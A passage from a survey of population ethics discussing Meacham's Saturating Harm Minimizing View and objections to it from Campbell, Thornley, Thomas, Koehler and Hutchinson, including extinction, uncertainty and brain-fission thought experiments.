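| 2 | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 | 11 |

The SHMV requires Option 1, so the agent must create only a bad life, although she could have created both Ella and Fred with good lives. As in Ross's case, the figures are the same whether or not Ella exists before the choice.

Campbell uses the case against Horton's theory and McDermott's revised one, but does not apply it to the SHMV. Horton's and McDermott's theories both permit Option 1, a result he calls "absurdly sadistic". McDermott's rule makes Option 1 the only permissible choice, because Fred can object to Option 2 by citing Option 3, and Ella can object to Option 3 by citing Option 1.

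The theorem covers every theory that permits harmless options. Someone suffers harm, in Campbell's sense, if she is worse off than she would have been under an alternative, or if she has a bad life and need not have existed. (He sets aside choices between different possible people, so that the theorem also applies to views that treat a shortfall from a different person's life as a wrong.) He proves that the following five principles cannot all be true:

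1. An option that harms no one is permissible.
2. An option that gives everyone who exists a bad life is wrong if an alternative would give all of them, and some additional people, equally good lives.
3. Suppose one option harms at most one person and another is even worse for her. If the second is not required in a straight choice between them, adding further options cannot make it required, so long as the first still harms no one else.
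4. A permissible option cannot exceed its alternatives without limit in both the number of people harmed and the harm to each of them.
5. The agent always has at least one permissible option.

The proof replaces Fred with a crowd. If the crowd is large enough, and its members' well-being under Option 3 is high enough, the fourth principle rules out Option 2. The second principle rules out Option 1. By the fifth, Option 3 is then permissible, and since it is the only permissible option, it is required.

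If only Options 1 and 3 are available, Option 1 harms no one, because −9 is the better of the two levels Ella could have. The first principle therefore permits Option 1, so Option 3 is not required. By the third principle, adding Option 2 cannot make Option 3 required, which contradicts the previous result.

The SHMV avoids the contradiction by giving up the second principle. Campbell considers this the second-least promising response, ahead only of accepting that every option may be wrong. Critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding up the results, also violates the second principle.

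Podgorski's theory gives up the fourth principle instead. It forbids Option 1 but permits Option 2, no matter how large the crowd is. Campbell thinks rejecting this principle is less bad than rejecting any of the others, so by his ranking the SHMV does worse than Podgorski's theory, which also keeps the asymmetry.

A defender might try to repair the view by removing the most harmful option and recalculating, which helped in Ross's case. It doesn't help here because Option 2 is removed first, and Ella is then better off at −9 than at −10, so the rule still requires Option 1.

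Another repair would give less weight to shortfalls in good lives. If each unit of Fred's shortfall counted for a thousandth of a unit of Ella's, Option 2 would do the least harm, about 1 unit. But with eleven people in Fred's position, Option 1 would again do the least harm.

To get the right answer however large the crowd, the view would need to give stricter priority to people who will exist anyway. Campbell considers a rule on which harm to them always outweighs shortfalls in the good lives of people whose existence depends on the choice. He tests it on Josie, who will exist whatever the agent does. She could live alone with a welfare of 100, at 101 with a crowd at 1, or at 99 with the same crowd at 99. The rule would require leaving the crowd at 1 rather than 99 to spare Josie a loss of 2.

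A defender could avoid that result by first minimising the amount by which lives fall below zero, and considering other harm only to break ties. Josie's case would then be harmless, because everyone in it has a good life. But when the same people exist in every outcome, this rule would let a million people fall from 100 to 1 to raise one person from −1 to 0.

Someone might instead reject the third principle by arguing that the crowd's happiness under Option 3 offsets the harm to Ella. Campbell replies with another example. Georgia can exist alone with welfare 100, at 101 with Hank at −1,000, or at 100 with Irving at 1,000. She is 1 worse off than she could be both when she is alone and when Irving exists. If Irving's happiness offset that harm, the agent would have a duty to create him, even though the two options differ only in whether he exists, and this would violate the asymmetry.

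Campbell concludes that the challenge also applies to the asymmetry itself. If we need not create happy people when doing so would make no one worse off, it is hard to see why we should have to make a miserable person worse off to create them.

### One choice or two

Thornley (2023, *Papers in Population Ethics*) argues that both narrow and wide person-affecting views fail. The argument starts from the choice between Healthy and Unhealthy, now called Bobby (welfare 100) and Amy (welfare 1).

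Narrow views permit creating either Amy or Bobby. Thornley argues against these views by adding the option of creating both at welfare level 2. If creating Amy alone is still permissible, the agent is permitted to give her a worse life than she could have had alongside Bobby, whose life would also be good. If creating both is permissible, the agent is permitted to leave Bobby at 2 when he could have been at 100. If only creating Bobby is permissible, adding a wrong option has made creating Amy wrong. The SHMV avoids this problem because it requires creating Bobby even before the option is added, though in Ross's case it too lets a wrong option make another one wrong.

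Thornley objects to wide views by splitting the choice in two. The agent first chooses between creating Amy and creating no one, and later between creating Bobby and creating no one. Wide views permit either option in each choice taken alone. But if the agent creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby, the result is the same as creating Amy in the original choice, which wide views forbid.

If a wide view permits the sequence, its verdicts depend on details that seem irrelevant. Suppose one lever creates Amy and a second prevents Bobby from existing. On such a view, the agent may pull one and then the other, but if someone ties the levers together, pulling both is wrong. Thornley adds that a prospective parent usually faces two successive choices, so the view would also permit the fourteen-year-old girl to have her child now.

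If a wide view forbids the sequence, past choices constrain later ones. To advise a friend on whether to have a child, you would need to know her earlier decisions. She would have to have the child if she already had one whose life was worse than the new child's would be, and she would have to refrain if she had once declined to have a child who would have been happier than this one.

The SHMV permits the second step. Once Amy exists, she is her own counterpart, so Bobby would be an additional person and the agent may decline to create him. Whether the view permits the first step depends on what creating Amy would lead to. Meacham assumes that every option has one definite outcome, which presumably includes what the agent goes on to do. The fourteen-year-old girl will have one child either way, so her first choice is effectively between a child at welfare 5 now and a child at welfare 10 later,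 and the view still requires her to wait. A defender can give a similar answer about the levers. If the agent can decide on both pulls at the outset, the plan to pull both does 99 units of harm, whether or not the levers are tied together.

This answer makes the verdict depend on what the agent would have done otherwise. Someone who would refuse to create Bobby either way is choosing only between Amy and no one, so she may create Amy and then refuse to create Bobby. Someone who would have created Bobby if she had not created Amy does wrong by taking the same two steps. Thornley objects to wide views that appeal to an agent's foresight or intentions, arguing that neither matters to Amy or Bobby, and the same objection seems to apply here.

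Other moral theories also raise the question of whether an agent may treat her own later choices as fixed. When a later choice would be wrong, they at least imply that she should change it. The SHMV does not imply this for the person who is determined to refuse Bobby, because it permits the refusal.

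## Whether the view requires, permits or forbids preventing extinction

The Saturating Harm Minimizing View (SHMV) can require people to prevent extinction, leave them free to choose, or forbid them to do so. Suppose ten people are alive now. They can either save humanity, so that many others live after them, or be the last generation.

| Situation | The ten if humanity survives | The ten if it dies out | Bad future lives | Harm of survival | Harm of extinction | Preventing extinction is |
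|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction costs the ten nothing | 10 each | 10 each | None | 0 | 0 | Optional |
| Extinction is bad for the ten | 10 each | 4 each | None | 0 | 60 | Required |
| Extinction is bad for the ten, but survival brings bad lives | 10 each | 4 each | 100 at −1 | 100 | 60 | Forbidden |
| Prevention is costly for the ten | 9 each | 10 each | None | 10 | 0 | Forbidden |

Each of the ten existing people is her own counterpart, and future people with good lives add no harm to either option. If extinction would lower the ten's welfare to 4, they have a duty to save humanity, but only for their own sake. If survival would also create a hundred people with welfare −1, the ten have a duty to let humanity die out, even if survival would create a trillion people with welfare +1,000 as well.

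If the only two options are preventing extinction and allowing it, the view permits preventing it as long as the total welfare gain to people already alive is at least as large as the total amount by which future lives fall below zero welfare.

Thornley credits an anonymous referee with an extreme version of the case in which preventing extinction harms someone alive. Everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. The SHMV forbids the scratch. Because the view counts harm to the agent like any other harm, it would forbid the scratch even if she were willing, unless scratching made her life better overall.

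### The Sikora-Holtug argument

Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug have argued that the asymmetry obliges us to die out. If we keep having children, most of them and their descendants will be happy, but a few will have lives not worth living. Under the asymmetry, we ought not to create the few and have no reason to create the many, so it seems we ought to stop reproducing. Meacham grants that intuitions about this case are much stronger than those about the Question of Creation, but he thinks the case is a bad test.

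Meacham objects that the case brings in considerations other than well-being, such as what the population wants, a supposed right to procreate, and the value of the species' survival in itself. Thomas agrees that these may matter but doubts that they matter enough, because trillions of future lives may be bad, and the view adds up the harm in those lives while disregarding all the good ones.

Meacham also denies that the argument works in realistic cases. Having a child has knock-on effects, and some people may end up worse off than their counterparts. But the same is true of not having one, and he sees no reason to expect more harm from having the child. To show that you should never procreate, a critic would have to show that having a child at any time, with any partner, does more harm than the alternatives. This is a good answer about one couple, since other people will go on having children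 whatever that couple does. It doesn't carry over to ending reproduction altogether, because there would soon be nobody left for that decision to affect.

His remaining reply is about uncertainty. Parents can't be sure that their child's life will be worth living, but whether the small risk that it won't be makes it wrong to have the child depends on how the view handles risk.

To avoid these complications, Meacham imagines a deity choosing between two worlds full of well-off people who will go on reproducing indefinitely. One world also contains two extra people, one as happy as you like and the other with a life only just not worth living. The SHMV tells the deity to leave the pair out, and Meacham no longer has the intuition that this is wrong. However, both worlds contain plenty of happy people, so the example tests whether one happy life can make up for one slightly bad one. That is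 easier to deny than the claim that a long and mostly happy future is worth having.

### Bombing the planet

In an online discussion of the paper, Arden Koehler, who had studied it as a researcher at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described a case about extinction. In the year 2100, seven billion people are alive, and a council of nuclear powers can destroy all life on the planet by bombing it. The bombing would lower the lifetime well-being of six billion people by 20 each and of the other billion by 9 each, for a total of 129 billion units of harm. If the council doesn't bomb the planet, ten trillion future people will have good lives and another trillion will have a lifetime well-being of −1. Those trillion lives add up to a trillion units of harm, nearly eight times as much as the bombing would cause, so the SHMV requires the bombing. Koehler expected a view of this kind to give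 no weight to the good future lives, but found it more radical than expected because future misery could so easily outweigh the premature deaths of everyone alive.

Someone who accepts the reasoning behind the asymmetry can reply that, on these figures, the bombing is right. The total view would also favour extinction if the future held more misery than happiness. But the SHMV favours it at a much lower level of misery, since the misery only has to exceed what living people would lose.

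Meacham joined the discussion and suggested that other things colour our reaction, including the killing of people without their consent and the loss of other species and of works of art. He proposed a variant that leaves our planet alone. An agent must create one of two new populations, whose members will live in machines that simulate a whole life:

- **The small population:** 7 billion people at −10.
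- **The large population:** 10 trillion people at +50, 6 billion at +10 and 1.001 trillion at −1.

Nobody in either population exists before the choice, so the matching differs from that in Koehler's case. Minimisation gives everyone in the small population a counterpart at −1. Each person therefore falls 9 short of their peak, for a total of 63 billion units of harm. In the large population, 7 billion of the people at −1 have counterparts at −10, so they count as unharmed. The other 994 billion have no counterparts, so their peak is 0 and each falls 1 short, for a total of 994 billion units. The SHMV therefore requires choosing the small population, by a wider margin than it required the bombing.

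Meacham said that this verdict didn't strike him as that bad, though his untutored intuition was probably that the agent must create the large population. The variant removes the killing, but it is hardly less of a problem for the view, because everyone in the small population is worse off than anyone in the large one, where more than nine lives in ten are good.

Another participant asked Meacham whether he holds the view himself and accepts that ensuring extinction is obligatory. He answered that he has no firm stance on which view is right. He sometimes leans towards the view in his paper, sometimes towards a more traditional person-affecting view, and sometimes towards some form of the total view.

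### Extinction without any bad lives

Michelle Hutchinson pointed out that the SHMV can require extinction even if every future life would be good. Humanity could often have either a more equal future or a less equal one, and each may leave some people worse off than their counterparts in the other. Meacham gave an example with three options, setting aside people who already exist:

- three future people at 1, 2 and 3;
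- three future people at 2 each;
- no future people.

The person at welfare level 1 has a counterpart at level 2, and one of the people at level 2 has a counterpart at level 3. Each populated future therefore contains 1 unit of harm. The empty future contains none, so the view requires it. The case has the same structure as Asymmetric Creation, but it concerns a whole future.

If living people lost 2 units in total from extinction, both populated futures would become permissible. But in futures with many billions of people, small differences in how well-being is spread can add up to more than living people would lose.

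Hutchinson blamed the verdict on the matching of different people. Meacham correctly replied that strict identity gives the same verdict if the same three people exist in both futures. But two long futures would soon contain different people, for the reasons Parfit gave. On a narrow harm-minimising view, nobody in either future could then have been better off, and all three options would be permissible. Saturation extends the problem to choices between futures with no people in common, so Hutchinson's complaint seems right.

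Koehler suggested that Meacham could deny that real choices ever offer more than two options, since a person either does a thing or does not. This is hard to reconcile with Meacham's definition of peak well-being, which covers every outcome the agent could bring about, because a government deciding on an energy policy can bring about many outcomes.

### Measuring harm under uncertainty

In the cases so far, the agent knows what each option would lead to. For cases of risk, Meacham suggests measuring harm by a person's expected well-being, which is the average of her possible levels, weighted by their probabilities.

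Thomas shows that the obvious alternative, minimising expected harm, would make almost all procreation wrong. Suppose that Eve, if we create her, will have well-being 100 unless a tossed coin lands on its edge, in which case she will have −1. Creating her carries a tiny expected harm and creating no one carries none, so the rule forbids creating her. Meacham's measure avoids this result because Eve's expected well-being is almost 100.

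The trouble with his measure starts when a person may or may not exist. Thomas compares three acts:

| Act | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Create Eve | 10 | 10 |
| Do not create Eve | 10 | Does not exist |
| Almost certainly do not create Eve | 15 | 15 if the coin lands on its edge; otherwise does not exist |

If non-existence counts as 0, not creating Eve harms her by 10, so we have a duty to create her, which contradicts the asymmetry. We could avoid this by adding that someone who is certain not to exist cannot be harmed. But in the last act Eve has a tiny chance of existing, so she can still be harmed. Her expected well-being there is close to 0, nearly 10 less than in the first act, and this loss outweighs Adam's gain of 5. It would then be permissible not to create Eve but wrong to give Adam an extra 5 while leaving her that tiny chance, which Thomas finds hard to believe.

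Averaging only over the cases in which Eve exists doesn't work either. Suppose we can give her a life at −10 for certain, or run a tiny risk of giving her a life at −11. By this measure, we should choose the certain bad life.

The difficulty matters for extinction because most efforts to prevent it only change the odds. Suppose a million future people will each have well-being 50 if humanity survives, and we can raise the chance of survival from 98% to 99%. With non-existence counted as 0, each person's expected well-being rises from 49 to 49.5, so their total expected well-being is 500,000 units lower if we do nothing. The exemption for people who are certain not to exist does not apply, since they will very probably exist. Meacham mentioned expected well-being to show that we need not die out, but on this reading his view can require large sacrifices to keep humanity going, much as the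 total view does.

### Thomas's theories of the asymmetry

Thomas starts from the idea that good lives can offset bad ones without there ever being a duty to create the good ones. In a 2019 talk, Thomas credits Joshua Gert with the underlying distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. If Eve and Cain would each have well-being 10 and Abel −1, the SHMV forbids creating all three, but Thomas thinks the two good lives may justify it.

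Thomas supports this with a version in which we know that one of three people will be at −1 but don't know which. Each of them has a good prospect, as Eve did with the coin. If we may create one person with such a prospect, it seems we may create three, and it is hard to see why learning who will be unlucky should make creating them wrong.

He develops four theories by combining two choices. A theory can be narrow or wide, which determines its answer to the non-identity problem. It can also be hard or soft. A hard theory forbids making existing people worse off overall to add good lives, while a soft one permits it if those lives are good enough.

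On Koehler's figures, three of the four theories forbid the bombing, provided the ten trillion good lives average more than 0.1. The good lives then offset the bad ones, leaving only the loss to living people, which counts against bombing. The fourth theory, the narrow, soft one, permits the council either to bomb or to hold back. It first subtracts the 129 billion units that living people would lose from the trillion units of future misery, leaving 871 billion in favour of bombing. The good lives can cancel that remainder, which makes holding back permissible but not required.

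Thomas tests his theories on a future of 10²⁰ people. If the agent does nothing, humanity will very probably have a great future, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a drab future, in which just as many people exist but their lives are on average barely worth living. The agent could remove either the risk of extinction or the risk of the drab future, with the same loss to people alive now. Thomas assumes that the total view would permit removing either risk and forbid doing nothing. He also assumes that the expected misery of the bad lives in the drab future is greater than the loss to people alive now.

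Both soft theories permit removing either risk, while both hard theories require removing the risk of the drab future. None of the four permits doing nothing, and Thomas thinks it would be difficult to alter the case so that any of them required preventing extinction. He uses a vote-counting rule called beatpath to turn comparisons between pairs of options into a verdict on all three. The rule excludes an option if a chain of reasons leads from it to another option and no equally strong chain leads back. A variant of the narrow, hard theory, which he tentatively rejects, requires doing nothing.

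The SHMV would agree with the hard theories here if we matched people separately for each way things could turn out and then minimised expected harm. But if the agent could also ensure extinction without making anyone alive worse off, doing so would cause no harm and would become a duty.

### Thornley's fission argument

Person-affecting views appeal to many people because they require less for the sake of the far future than the total view does. Thornley imagines a donor who could use $4,500 either to save a child from malaria, adding about 70 years of good life, or to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the second option adds about 700 years of good life in expectation. If only losses to living people count, as they do in the SHMV's simplest cases, the donor should save the child, because the second option would give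 the eight billion people alive now a combined expected gain of less than a millionth of a life.

In a more demanding case, the present generation can make its own wonderful lives barely worth living to make that long future more probable. The total view, applied to expected well-being, requires this sacrifice if it raises the probability by at least about eight in a hundred million. (Thornley gives eight in ten million, but eight billion lives divided by 10¹⁷ is a tenth of that.) The SHMV forbids the sacrifice even when it is certain to work. If we measured harm by expected well-being and counted non-existence as 0, the SHMV would require the sacrifice for about the same increase in probability as the total view does, provided the future people had some chance of existing without it.

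Thornley argues that the advantage is largely illusory, using cases in which one person divides into two. In one case, surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her psychology, and her stream of consciousness would continue into each of them. If Anna does not split, she will have well-being 80. If she splits, she will have 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty will each have 100 after it.

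If a hard view treats Lefty and Righty as extra people, whose good lives give us no reason to create them, it forbids the operation because it lowers Anna from 80 to 70. Yet the operation seems good for her. If only Lefty woke up, Anna would have everything that matters in survival and a wonderful life ahead, and it is hard to see how Righty's existence could make that worse.

Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Anna would have 80 without the operation. With it, she would have 10 beforehand, and Lefty and Righty would have 60 each afterwards. Thornley argues that the operation would be better for her in three steps. Having 10 and then continuing as Lefty at 90 would be better for her than having 80, adding Righty at 10 would not make her worse off, and 60 each is better than 90 and 10. But at half weight the operation gives her a total of only 70, which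 is less than 80, so the view still forbids it.

If Lefty and Righty count in full, the view again requires the great sacrifice. If humans reproduced by splitting every 70 years, with one successor dying soon afterwards and the other living for another 70 years, everyone in the long future would be a successor of someone alive now. The view would then require the present generation to give up nearly everything for a tiny increase in the probability of that future.

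On the most natural reading, Meacham's four conditions make Lefty and Righty extra people. Anna exists before the choice, so her counterpart is Anna before the operation, at 70. Because matching is one-to-one, Lefty and Righty have no counterparts. The operation does 10 units of harm and leaving Anna unsplit does none, so the SHMV forbids the operation. It also forbids the great sacrifice in the world of splitting humans. The view therefore keeps its advantage, but it ignores what seems to be good for Anna.

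Other accounts of who survives don't help much. If Anna survives as Lefty, the SHMV requires the operation, which gives her a well-being of 170. But if Lefty and Righty would have 60 each, her well-being with the operation would be only 70, and the SHMV would forbid it, although Thornley has argued that it is better for her. David Lewis held that two people share the body from the start. If so, the SHMV gives no verdict, because both people exist before the choice and need different counterparts, but the outcome without the operation contains only one person.

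A defender could instead count Lefty's and Righty's well-being as part of Anna's own. The operation then gives her a well-being of 270, so the SHMV requires the operation. But counting well-being this way also makes the great sacrifice a duty among humans who split.

Whether that is a serious problem depends on what was wrong with the original sacrifice. If the objection was that living people had to give up good lives for strangers who need never exist, splitting removes it, because the people making the sacrifice now have a stake in the future it is meant to secure. Thornley thinks both sacrifices are implausible because people must give up so much for a tiny chance of success, but admits to having no further argument.

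Thornley argues about a related case that if successors count in full, we could have a duty to split one happy person, adding another happy life, rather than relieve someone else's suffering. A defender cannot call this a bet on the sufferer's own future, because the sufferer gains nothing from the split.
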